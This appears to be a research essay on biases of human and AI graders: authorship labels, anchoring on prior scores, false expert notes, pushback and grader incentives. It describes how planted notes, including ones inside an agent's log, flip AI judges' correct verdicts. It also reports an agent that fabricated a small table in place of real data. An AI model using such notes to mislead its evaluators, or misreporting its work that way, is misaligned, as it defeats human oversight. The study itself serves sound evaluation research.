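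A clear rule doesn't protect a verdict from beliefs about authorship if the grader can't check the rule or doesn't bother to. One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram, here a text without the letter "e". The human version never breaks the rule, and GPT-4's breaks it nine times. People chose GPT-4's version in 12 of 31 cases with correct labels and 6 of 33 with swapped ones, so labeling it as human gave it no advantage. The drop could easily be chance. AI judges chose it in 11 of 38 cases with correct labels and 23 of 36 with swapped ones, and GPT-4o Mini even praised it for leaving out the letter. Language models process text in chunks longer than a letter and have often been bad at spelling tasks.

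It is unclear why AI judges reacted more strongly. Haverals and Martin suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to defer to human work, but they didn't compare models with and without such training. *Label Effects* (2026), a study of trust judgments, combined eye-tracking of people with measurements inside language models. People relied heavily on the source label, and the models' internal attention was denser on the label than on the content, especially when the label was "human". This fits the idea that both use the label as a shortcut, but the letter-counting experiment by Xue and colleagues showed that attention inside a model is weak evidence of influence.

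Response times in the Queneau experiment suggest the same for people. Participants took about 116 seconds to reach a verdict without labels and about 90 seconds with them. The labels might have inclined participants toward one answer from the start, or participants might have read less.

### Small effects and missing ones

Source labels don't always matter this much. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each of 254 people one of two very short stories, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each person was randomly assigned to see the story credited to J. Taylor, "an American short fiction writer", credited to Claude, or with no author line. Average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. The differences were not statistically significant, and the AI label scored higher than no label, which would be unexpected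 if labelling a story as AI-written lowered its ratings.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest penalty. The group averages and spreads give a rough 95% interval of −0.2 to 0.6 points for the human label's advantage, and a true difference of half a point would matter in many comparisons between models. The setup should also produce a smaller effect than the Queneau experiment, because readers rated one story on its own and never had to choose between a human and a machine.

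Todasco and Cesare excluded 43 of the 300 people they recruited because they couldn't correctly identify the author named on their story's label. The remaining readers had clearly noticed the label, since they guessed that the human author had spent about 148 minutes on the story and that Claude had spent about 6. Readers who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more, but they may have guessed a longer time because they liked it.

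The label's effect also depended on what readers thought of AI. Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had the AI label, but this difference disappeared among readers with a high opinion of AI. A label can therefore distort many individual verdicts and still leave the average nearly unchanged. Whether an AI label appears to matter could then depend on which graders a developer hires.

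A much larger experiment found that labeling a news article as AI-generated slightly lowered its perceived accuracy. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The statement lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy, but had no detectable effect on support for it or on concern about misinformation.

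Half of the participants read a short, neutral description of generative AI before the article. Wang and colleagues' estimates imply that the label carried a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the description and 0.08 with it, although they had expected the description to increase the penalty. They ran the survey in mid-2024, when about half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Some of the penalty may have been a reaction to something unfamiliar, and it could be smaller or larger now.

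### Model names and advance descriptions

Most developers compare AI models with other AI models, so the label that matters to them is the model's name. Researchers listed model names as a possible source of bias early on. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) calls the effect of showing or hiding them "compassion-fade bias".

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested what happens when people believe they are using a better or worse model than they are. Each of 162 people read a page giving a model's name, release year and capability scores, then worked with one of six GPT or Claude models. For a third of them, the page was accurate. For the others, it described a stronger or weaker model from the same family, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5.

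Before using the model, people who had read an exaggerated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an unduly modest one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close. GPT-5's scores for the finished work depended on the model people actually used, not on the description. Their performance on the tasks also didn't predict how their opinion of the model changed. A better predictor was whether they felt the model had met their expectations, which the description had helped to set.

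The description also changed how people used the model, so this was not a fixed-output test. In a task of inventing funny acronyms, people who had been promised too much sent more and shorter messages and stayed closer to the model's wording. Two people with the same model could therefore have had quite different sessions. The result still matters for surveys that ask users how good a model is. Morabito and colleagues extend the warning to public leaderboards, but it applies less to ones that hide the models' names until after the vote.

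AI judges react to more specific descriptions too. UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a news report from the University of Zurich, describes language models that changed their evaluations of identical texts once they were told who had written them. They were strongly biased against Chinese authors and generally trusted humans more than other AIs. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found a similar preference for expertise, with models following answers attributed to human experts more than answers attributed to other models. (That experiment showed the models someone else's answer before they gave their own, which is closer to the influence of an earlier reviewer.)

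### When the output doesn't match the expectation

A label lets graders form their own expectations, which may differ from person to person, but an experimenter can also state the expectation directly. In two experiments with a combined sample of 1,260, Sun, Dillion and colleagues used opening statements to raise or lower expectations about a set of suggestions (*From Expectation to Evaluation*, CHI conference on human-computer interaction, 2026). Both people and language models gave higher scores to suggestions of the same quality when the opening statements set higher expectations.

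The distortion grew as the gap between expectation and actual quality widened. This may sound as if graders become less careful when an output surprises them, but a grader who always gives expectation the same weight would produce the same pattern. Suppose the score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × expectation

Suppose a grader expects a 9 out of 10 and gives that expectation a weight, w, of 0.2. The distortion is w times the gap between expectation and quality, so an output that deserves an 8 gets 8.2, and one that deserves a 4 gets 5. A good reputation therefore inflates the scores of a model's worst outputs the most, and those are the outputs a grader most needs to catch.

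Disappointment could have the opposite effect and lower the score. A grader who expects an output worth a 9 and finds one worth a 4 might give it a 3 out of irritation. Morabito's participants lowered their opinion of an oversold model after using it, but not enough to remove its advantage.

Sun and colleagues also report that people tended to adjust their evaluations without being aware of it, while language models changed theirs in a consistent and traceable way. This consistency makes the bias easier to measure, but a judge's explanation may still omit it, as happened with the judges that didn't mention their labels.

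### The case for using the source

There is a serious argument that the influence of a source label, treated so far as a fault, is often good reasoning. A model's track record is evidence about its next output, and a grader who wants to reach the right verdict should use all the evidence, including that record.

Bayes' rule supports this, because a track record belongs in the prior odds. Even the weighted average above can be the right way to estimate quality. When a grader's impression is unreliable, moving the estimate toward the source's usual standard reduces the average error, and w should be larger the less reliable the impression is.

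People often scrutinize work more or less closely depending on who produced it, and this is widely accepted. An editor checks a new reporter's figures more carefully than those of a colleague with twenty years of accurate work, and a newspaper that forbade this would waste a lot of effort on checking. Suspicion can also be useful. *Bias in the loop* describes an experiment in which people reviewed AI suggestions. Participants who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall than those who favored it. But the experimenters didn't assign these attitudes at random, so the skeptics may have been more careful in general. They may also have flagged more suggestions, which would raise their accuracy if many of the suggestions were wrong.

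The argument excuses a label effect in these experiments only if the label carries real information about the quality being judged. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) makes a similar distinction between reference information that helps establish whether an answer is correct and social cues that can sway a judge without providing reliable evidence. A model's measured error rate on quarterly briefs is real information, while an author's nationality is almost no evidence of whether an argument is coherent. For the Queneau texts, an "AI" label would have been a poor guide to which version graders preferred when they saw no labels.

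The argument also doesn't justify letting a reputation outweigh strong evidence, such as nine forbidden letters in a lipogram, or counting the reputation twice.

These are objections to using the source badly. Someone can accept all of them and still think that a careful grader with an accurate track record should use the source. That seems right for a firm deciding whether to send one particular brief to a client.

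### When the verdict is supposed to measure the source

Letting beliefs about the source influence verdicts becomes a problem when those verdicts are used to measure how good the source is, as they are in benchmarks and many release decisions. A developer adds up the passes and treats the total as evidence about the model. If the grader used a belief about the model to decide those passes, the total partly reflects what the grader already believed.

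Suppose two models each write 100 outputs, 70 of which are sound. For each model, a grader can judge 60 of the outputs from the text but can't tell whether the other 40 are sound. The clear and unclear outputs are equally good on average, so 42 of the 60 clear ones and 28 of the 40 unclear ones are sound. The grader judges every clear output correctly, but trusts the first model and distrusts the second, and so passes all of the first model's unclear outputs and fails all of the second's.

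The trusted model scores 42 + 40 = 82, while the other gets no points for its unclear outputs and scores 42. The grader's prior beliefs account for the entire 40-point gap between two equally good models. The grader may still have reasoned correctly from those beliefs. Someone who thinks one model is right 90% of the time and the other 30% should pass the first model's unclear outputs and fail the second's.

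Correcting the grader's beliefs would not always make the comparison accurate. With accurate beliefs, the grader would expect 70% of the unclear outputs from both models to be sound, pass them all, and score both models at 82. Those scores are too high, but they are equal. Now suppose the second model produces only 45 sound outputs in 100, 27 among the clear ones and 18 among the unclear ones, and the grader knows both models' true rates. The grader's best guess is still to pass every unclear output from the first model, but now to fail every unclear output from the second. The scores are 82 and 27, a gap of 55 points when the true gap is 25.

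No other way of handling the unclear outputs would give this grader more correct verdicts on average. It judges 88 of the first model's 100 outputs correctly and 82 of the second model's 100. But its errors all favor the first model, because it passes 12 of that model's flawed outputs and fails 18 of the second model's sound ones. So a grader with accurate beliefs and good reasoning can give the best possible verdicts on individual outputs and still exaggerate the difference between models.

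Asking graders for probabilities instead of passes and fails reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. In the original example, where both models are equally good, suppose a grader gives each unclear output a 90% or a 30% chance of being sound, depending on which model the grader thinks produced it. The expected totals would be 78 and 54. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 24, but it still comes entirely from the grader's prior beliefs. If those beliefs happened to be accurate, the totals would be right, but the grader would have learned nothing from the unclear outputs.

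A grader has to make some assumption about unclear outputs, but that assumption doesn't have to depend on which model wrote them. A grader who doesn't know the source might pass every unclear output, fail every one, or toss a coin. In the original example, this gives both models 82, 42 or about 62. None of these scores is the correct 70, but all of them correctly show that the models are equal. A shared rule can still favor one model when one writes more unclear outputs than the other. That error comes from the outputs rather than from the grader's beliefs about who wrote them, and the developer can detect it by counting how many of each model's outputs the grader found unclear.

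The two uses of a verdict therefore call for different treatment of the source, and a firm that needs both can handle them in separate steps. The grader judges each output without regard to who wrote it, and the manager deciding whether to send the brief then combines that verdict with the model's track record. If the grader has already factored in the model's reputation and the manager does so again, the reputation counts twice, even though each of them reasoned sensibly.

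The error can also sustain itself. Once the developer publishes scores of 82 and 42, the next grader has a seemingly solid reason to trust the first model and distrust the second. That grader passes and fails the unclear outputs in the same way and arrives at 82 and 42 again. The repeated benchmark would seem to confirm the original result, but the scores match only because the second grader had read the first one's scores.

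## Earlier scores and opinions shown to the grader

The grader who repeated the benchmark had seen only the models' overall scores, but many graders see an earlier verdict on the output they are judging. A colleague may have left a note on it, a cheaper model may have screened it, or it may be a second draft still labeled with the first draft's score. An earlier verdict can be useful evidence, but it can also distort the grader's own judgment.

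### Anchoring, deference and confirmation bias

Anchoring happens when a grader's verdict shifts toward a number the grader has already seen. Deference happens when a grader adopts someone else's verdict over their own finding. Confirmation bias happens when a grader seeks or interprets evidence in ways that fit a view they already hold.

Suppose the firm scores briefs from 0 to 10, and the brief with the incorrect 12% growth rate arrives with a senior reviewer's score of 9. In anchoring, a grader who finds the mistake and would normally give a 3 settles on a 5 after seeing the 9. In deference, a grader who is sure of the mistake enters a 9 anyway because the reviewer is senior. Confirmation bias can affect the search for evidence, as when a grader sees that the two revenue figures match the filing, takes this as proof that the reviewer was right, and never calculates the growth rate. It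 can also affect how a grader reads the evidence, as when someone calculates 15% and decides that the brief must mean growth after inflation.

### A random earlier score

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations, just after a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65. The estimates were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave AI judges a similarly uninformative number. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing score. GPT-5.2 wrote five texts each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions, all meant to be competent but not exceptional.

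Each judge scored every text under three conditions: with no history in the prompt, with a line identifying the text as a revision, and with that line plus an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew the prior score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it was unrelated to the text's quality. The table compares the prompts that included a prior score with those that had no history.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Cohen's d | Change in share passed |
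|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −0.44 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −0.67 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −0.25 | −4.4 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −0.71 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −0.51 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −0.18 | −5.7 points |
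| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | −0.09 | +0.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 | −0.02 | +4.2 points |

Cohen's d (unrelated to d') is the change divided by the typical spread of the judge's scores. It is largest for Llama-3.2-3B, whose scores otherwise varied little. Seven of the eight intervals lie below zero, two of them barely. The practical effect depends on how many texts score near the passing mark. Showing Claude 4.5 Sonnet an uninformative number lowered its pass rate by 22 percentage points.

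It is less clear whether this is anchoring in the strict sense. If it were, a prior score of 1 should lower a verdict more than a prior score of 3.9. GPT-4.1's verdicts on one summary fit that pattern, rising by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score. On one piece of creative writing, however, its average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and the size of the prior score made almost no difference. That looks more like a reaction to being told that the text had already fallen short. All the prior scores were below the passing mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would have raised the verdicts.

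Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard prior scores didn't reduce the drop in its average score for the summary, which was 0.43 points without the instruction and 0.46 with it. With the instruction, lower prior scores no longer led to lower scores, but the judge still marked the summary down whenever a prior score was present. Telling it to analyze each criterion step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points.

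The instruction worked better when the earlier verdict was a label rather than a score. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort messages from a company's compliance system into three categories, with human labels as the standard. Adding a wrong label to the prompt as the earlier verdict lowered accuracy on 219 messages from 76.3% to 68.5%, and GPT-4.1 changed 17 of its 167 correct verdicts to the supplied label. With the instruction, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was present. The researchers tested the instruction on only one summary and one set of messages, so the difference between scores and labels may not hold elsewhere.

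In the same experiment, GPT-4.1 corrected fewer of an earlier classifier's mistakes when it could see the classifier's label. Of 222 other messages that the classifier had mislabeled, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it couldn't see the label and only 11.3% when it could.

### A false note from an expert

A judge that can check the facts itself should be harder to mislead with an earlier verdict than one that sees only a text. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune*, using judges that evaluate AI agents. These agents are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps. One agent, for example, had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge had its own tools and a log of the agent's steps, and was told to investigate before deciding whether the agent had succeeded.

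Four judges each graded every run three times without a note, and the researchers took each judge's majority verdict. Each judge then graded the run three more times with a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed it and confidently reached the opposite verdict. Automated tests supplied the correct verdict, so the note was false whenever the judge's majority verdict had been right. The table gives the harmful flip rate, which is the share of correct verdicts that the note changed to incorrect ones.

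| Judge | Database tasks | File tasks | Web research | Terminal tasks | Bug fixes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 40% | 36% | 39% | 37% | 40% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 57% | 14% | 33% | 12% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 29% | 6% | 14% | 36% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 3% | 17% |

The note overturned correct verdicts in every cell, at rates from 3% to 77%. The paper's headline figure of up to 40% matches the average for Opus 4.7. The 77% figure is among the least precise because it is based on only 47 verdicts, 36 of which were overturned.

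Opus 4.7 was narrowly the most accurate judge without notes, getting 76.3% of verdicts right, but it was also the most easily misled. If notes appeared only where they were false, its accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four, while Sonnet 4.6's would fall only from 74.7% to 66.8%. A developer who chose a judge by its accuracy on clean prompts would therefore have chosen the worst one for prompts with misleading notes.

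Brown and colleagues suggest that judges are harder to mislead when the work is easy to verify, as with bug fixes, where the judge can run tests. The table supports this only in part. Sonnet and Qwen changed correct verdicts least often on bug fixes, but the other two judges changed about 36% of theirs. Sonnet's 3% is hard to interpret because Sonnet had produced the bug fixes it was judging.

### Wording, source and direction

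In a much weaker version of the note, the writer admitted to having only skimmed the run and thought the agent might not have finished. This version still flipped 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the confident expert's note.

To find out which parts of a note matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 failed runs and a list of seven or nine types of error. They measured the share of previously unmarked types that the judge marked as present after reading a note. That share was 46% to 65% when the note asserted that the errors were present, and 22% to 24% when it told the judge to check for the same errors. A reviewer who wants a second opinion should therefore ask a question instead of stating a conclusion.

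Confident wording had more effect than cautious wording. The share was 62% with "definitely", 41% with "likely" and 22% with "possibly". The claimed source mattered too. An assertion attributed to nobody already had a large effect, at 62%. Attributing it to a domain expert raised the share to 80%, and attributing it to an earlier AI judge lowered it to 38%. The runs really had failed, so some of the additional errors may have been genuine. The percentages therefore measure how strongly each note moved the judge, not how much harm it did.

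The note's position also mattered. With an expert's note, the figure was 77% when the note was in the judge's standing instructions, 66% when it was in a message at the end, and 43% when it was a line inside the agent's log. A developer who adds a reviewer's comment to the instructions is therefore using the most influential of the three positions.

False claims of failure usually overturned a larger share of correct grades than false claims of success. On the file tasks, a false claim of failure overturned 50% of correct passes, while a false claim of success overturned 18% of correct fails. The database, web and terminal tasks showed the same pattern. Graders may find it easier to find a debatable flaw in good work than to explain away a broken result. Bug fixes were the exception, with false claims of failure overturning 21% of correct passes and false claims of success overturning 36%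 of correct fails. In those runs, the agent had often already produced passing tests, which Brown and colleagues suspect made a fail harder to justify.

### How correct verdicts flipped

Brown and colleagues then compared each judge's investigation with and without the note. Three AI models voted on which of three failures best explained each harmful flip.

The most common type of harmful flip among the Claude judges was "over-trust", in which the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. This accounted for 67% of Sonnet's harmful flips and 75% of Opus's. In the customer-record case, the judge counted all 200 records in the database and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then added, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence," and marked the run as a failure.

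The over-trust category is slightly wider than deference as defined above, because it also includes judges that reinterpreted their evidence. In one web research task, an agent had to identify five museum instruments. It called one a huqin, but the museum's title was "Erhu", a particular kind of huqin. The judge treated this as a minor inaccuracy and passed the answer when it hadn't seen the note. When it had, it showed confirmation bias by reading the evidence to fit the note and citing the same fact as a reason to fail the answer.

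Another failure was "under-investigation", a form of confirmation bias in the search for evidence. An agent had to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees, but made up a table of 12 and analyzed that instead. Without a note about the work, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, discovered that the agent hadn't used them and scored the work 25 out of 100 for completeness. After reading a note that the work was complete, the judge examined only the small table, called the made-up data a minor concern and gave a 95.

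The third failure was "hallucination", in which the judge invented a reason for the flip. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted all nine files correctly, then failed the run, claiming that the real test would check a different folder. The open-weight judges, Qwen and GPT-OSS, had more failures of the last two kinds than the Claude judges.

Sorting flips into categories requires judgment, so three people independently labeled 97 of them without seeing the AI models' labels. Their majority labels were 73% over-trust, 18% under-investigation and 9% hallucination. The AI models had chosen the hallucination label nearly three times as often as the people did, but over-trust was the most common label for both.

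An expert's opinion, like a model's track record, deserves weight when the evidence is unclear, but not enough to outweigh a count of all 200 records. If the judge still suspects that the expert noticed a requirement the judge missed, it should look for that requirement and not fail the run without finding one.

### What the mitigations removed

The notes also did some good. When a judge had been wrong, the contradicting note was right, and the judge often corrected itself. Brown and colleagues call the share of wrong verdicts corrected in this way the helpful flip rate. They tested four mitigations on Sonnet 4.6:

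- The guard instruction was one line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable and telling the judge to decide from the evidence.
- The evidence checklist made the judge list the task's requirements and cite something it had observed for each.
- The learned skill was a short guide to careful judging, which the researchers derived from the judge's past runs.
- The sufficiency gate was a second check that overturned any fail that cited no specific problem.

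The last column of the table below combines the two rates for a judge that gets 75 of 100 verdicts right without a note, which is about Sonnet's level. The judge then reads a note contradicting each verdict.

| Mitigation | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69 |
| Guard instruction | 5% | 12% | 74 |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 68 |
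| Learned skill | 8% | 13% | 72 |
| Sufficiency gate | 16% | 29% | 70 |

Brown and colleagues emphasize that the mitigations often removed more helpful flips than harmful ones. The guard instruction lowered the rate of helpful flips by 18 percentage points and the rate of harmful flips by only 13. But this judge started with three times as many correct verdicts as wrong ones, so the instruction still recovered five of the six verdicts lost to the notes. The evidence checklist left the judge slightly worse off than no mitigation, because it prevented few harmful flips and many helpful ones. These results are probably optimistic, since the researchers knew what kind of note the judge would see when they wrote the guard instruction and the learned skill.

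Removing the note would leave 75 correct verdicts, and none of the mitigations does better. A better mitigation would keep the corrections that rest on new evidence, which made up about a third of the helpful flips across the four judges. In one case, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's list of favorites, but the website blocked access to the list. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was true. When a note told it that the run had failed, it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't on the list.

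A warning may only move a judge from trusting the earlier record to ignoring it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges on whether documents were up to date and gave them a record that was sometimes incomplete. The judges relied on the incomplete record and missed faults they had caught when given only the texts. When a warning said the record was incomplete, or the wording gave it less authority, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of these faults, but their false alarms also returned to about the same level as without a record. A judge that weighed the record and the texts item by item should have kept more of the benefits of both.

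### A shift toward leniency that helped

A judge's earlier work can change its later verdicts even when that work concerned a different output. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three AI judges look for errors in step-by-step solutions to math problems. In one condition, the prompt included an earlier exchange in which the same model had checked another solution and then carried out a repair. In the comparison condition, the earlier exchange was of similar length but involved no checking. The instructions and the solution to be judged were the same in both conditions.

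The completed check and repair made the judges more lenient. Their false alarm rate on correct solutions fell by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points relative to the comparison condition, with a drop in all 15 combinations of the three judges and five instruction wordings.

The judges also graded solutions with known errors, so the researchers could calculate sensitivity and criterion. In all 15 combinations, the criterion moved toward less flagging than with a prompt that had no earlier exchange. None showed a reliable change in sensitivity, although the experiment could detect only fairly large changes.

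The judge that changed most, Ministral-3-14B, shows why this can be an improvement. On its own, it flagged 96.9% of flawed solutions and 69.1% of correct ones. After the earlier check and repair, it flagged 95.7% and 62.6%. By the formulas for d' and c, its sensitivity stayed at about 1.4 while its criterion rose from −1.2 to −1.0. On 100 flawed and 100 correct solutions, its correct verdicts would rise from 128 to 133. It was no better at recognizing errors, but it had been flagging far too many solutions, so requiring more evidence brought it closer to a sensible balance.

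This assumes that the false alarms were real mistakes, but a flag on a "correct" solution could instead reflect a higher standard of rigor. To check, one of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms. The judge was wrong in 41 of them and had applied a strict but defensible reading in 8. In the remaining one, the human label was probably mistaken. One of the flags described the calculation as correct but still marked its logic as faulty.

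Whether the shift toward leniency helps depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm, and on how often the judges raise false alarms to begin with. For every 100 flawed and 100 correct solutions, the judges raised 6.5 fewer false alarms and missed 1.2 more errors. A developer who considers a missed error six times as bad as a false alarm would have been better off without the shift. When the researchers let the two Qwen judges reason at length first, the false-alarm rate started at only about 6%. The earlier exchange still made those judges more lenient, but it no longer raised the average of their accuracy on flawed solutions and their accuracy on correct ones.

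The cause is uncertain. Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite earlier research in which AI judgments drifted toward the tone of the preceding conversation. If that were the cause, an exchange that reported an error should have produced more false alarms. In Ministral it produced even fewer than an ordinary exchange did, and the results for the other two judges were unclear. The effect also isn't universal. The earlier exchange slightly increased false alarms in one of two Gemma models that the researchers had excluded because explicit instructions to be lenient or strict hardly changed their verdicts.

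### Opinions from other agents

In some systems, several AI agents discuss a question before one of them gives the final answer, and a judge may see the discussion as well as the answer. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* simulated this with opinions from six named people, who all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. An agent answered a question, read the opinions and answered again. Judges then rated the second answer, once with the opinions visible and once without.

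On questions that invite common misconceptions, the judges reacted in opposite directions to the opinions they were shown. Mistral-7B rated an answer higher when shown six correct opinions and lower when shown six wrong ones. Four other judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B hardly reacted. A judge that lowers its rating after reading six correct opinions may be comparing the answer with better ones. The experiment can't confirm this, because its measure of the judges' reactions doesn't account for whether the answer agreed with the opinions. As with the AI labels, opposite reactions could cancel out in a panel's average.

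The opinions changed the answers too. A separate classifier estimated how strongly each answer supported the wrong claim. The average was 14% when the agent answered again without reading opinions and 33% when it answered after reading six wrong ones. If the judges could see the opinions, a researcher who used their ratings to measure this harm would overestimate it with Mistral and underestimate it with GPT-4o.

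### Pushback after the verdict

An opposing opinion can also change a judge's choice after it has decided, even if the judge chooses consistently when the prompt is repeated. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two responses for 100 prompts. When the researchers repeated the prompt, 2 of 200 choices changed, and when they neutrally asked the judges to reconsider, none did. When they argued for the response the judge had rejected, 49% of choices reversed, and 74% did when the challenge mentioned experts who disagreed.

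Some of these reversals may have been a reaction to being questioned at all, rather than deference to the challenger's opinion. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers picked the response to argue for without regard to the judge's choice, so the challenge sometimes supported the verdict. Only 19.4% of choices reversed, and they moved away from the response the challenger favored about as often as toward it.

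*Jagged Judges* (2026), a larger study from Meta, tested nine newer models on 14 grading tasks, such as deciding whether a response was unsafe or whether an AI had written a text. Trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. On tasks with two possible verdicts, telling the judges ten times in a row that three independent reviewers disagreed reversed 25% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the task. Another AI model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies changed 62% to 91% of verdicts across all 14 tasks.

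These rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use because the researchers chose borderline cases. On an unselected sample from one task, the share of verdicts changed by scripted pushback was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive persuader was just as successful. Most AI judges currently give one verdict and never receive a reply. That would change if, for example, users could appeal an automated moderation decision.

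Where *Jagged Judges* had correct answers to compare with, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted pushback were away from the truth, as were 70% with the adaptive persuader. This can happen even when correct verdicts are no easier to overturn than wrong ones, because an accurate judge starts with more correct verdicts. In Dutta and Moharir's first experiment, which used human preferences as the standard, judges were initially right about 68% of the time. Challenges reversed 45% of their correct verdicts and 54% of their wrong ones. Out of 100 verdicts, about 31 correct ones became wrong and 17 wrong ones became correct. With a judge this accurate, challenges improve grading only if they overturn wrong verdicts at more than twice the rate of correct ones.

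## When the grader has a stake in the verdict

A stake gives a grader a reason to want an output to be good or bad, whereas an earlier verdict gives the grader a reason to think it is. The two often occur together, since the colleague who praises a model may also have built it.

### Directional and accuracy motives

Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that motives affect judgment through ordinary reasoning processes. A person with an accuracy motive chooses the reasoning methods that seem most appropriate, while a person with a directional motive chooses those most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

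A directional motive does not let people believe whatever they like. In Kunda's account, they need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, so they search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want. They don't notice that the search is one-sided. A grader who wants to pass the brief might remember that analysts sometimes report growth after inflation, which could excuse the 12%. A grader who wants to fail it has no reason to think of that. If the brief had claimed growth of 90%, neither grader could have found an excuse. (Whether a motive can also change how the evidence looks to the grader is a separate question.)

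Wanting to be accurate often reduces bias. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgments, or had another reason to want them right, relied less on ethnic stereotypes when grading essays and anchored less when estimating probabilities. But those people had no reason to prefer a particular conclusion, so the experiments don't show what happens when a grader wants to be accurate but also prefers one verdict.

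Critics in the 1970s objected that directional motives might explain nothing, since people's earlier beliefs alone could lead them to favor a conclusion. Similarly, a grader who passes their own team's model may want it to succeed, or may expect it to be good because they know how carefully the team works.

One payment scheme can create both motives. Suppose the firm pays a grader a $5 bonus for each correct verdict but requires a written explanation for each fail, and the grader values the time this takes at $2. If p is the grader's estimate of the chance that the brief is flawed, a fail is worth 5p − 2 on average and a pass is worth 5(1 − p). A fail pays better only when

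5p − 2 > 5(1 − p), or p > 0.7

If a fail required no explanation, the threshold would be 0.5. The bonus rewards accuracy, but a fail takes extra work, so a grader who is 65% sure that the brief is flawed does better by passing it. Raising the bonus to $20 would lower the threshold to 0.55. But checking every verdict is expensive. If the firm checks one verdict in ten and pays the $5 only when the check confirms it, a correct verdict earns 50 cents on average, which is never enough to justify the work of explaining a fail.

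### Psychologists hired by one side

In some American trials, the prosecution or the defense pays a forensic psychologist to score how dangerous an offender is. Scores from real cases can't show whether being paid by one side biases the psychologist, because attorneys look for experts who already lean their way. To avoid this problem, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from the same files. The researchers deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others into believing they were working for the defense.

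The experts first trained for two days on two common risk instruments. A few weeks later, they returned for what they believed was a real consultation and met an attorney who was part of the deception. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the attorney made slightly slanted remarks, such as that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and hinted at future paid work. Each expert received $400 regardless of the scores.

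The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense, by up to 0.85 in Cohen's d. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give an offender a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert would about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

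Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that prosecution experts scored the three main cases an average of about three points higher on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised than defense experts did. In 29% of all possible pairings, the prosecution's expert scored the case more than six points higher than the defense's, a gap that ordinary scoring error should produce in fewer than 3%. The two sides differed less on the Static-99, which leaves less to the expert's judgment. That fits Kunda's idea that people need room to justify the conclusion they want.

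The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show which side's experts shifted their scores, or whether either side's scores were right. The attorney's remarks also gave the experts an expectation about the offenders as well as a client to please, and either could have changed the scores. The Association for Psychological Science reported that some experts showed no bias. When Murrie and colleagues later sent participants the results, public-sector experts thought private practitioners were the ones vulnerable to bias, and older experts blamed younger ones.

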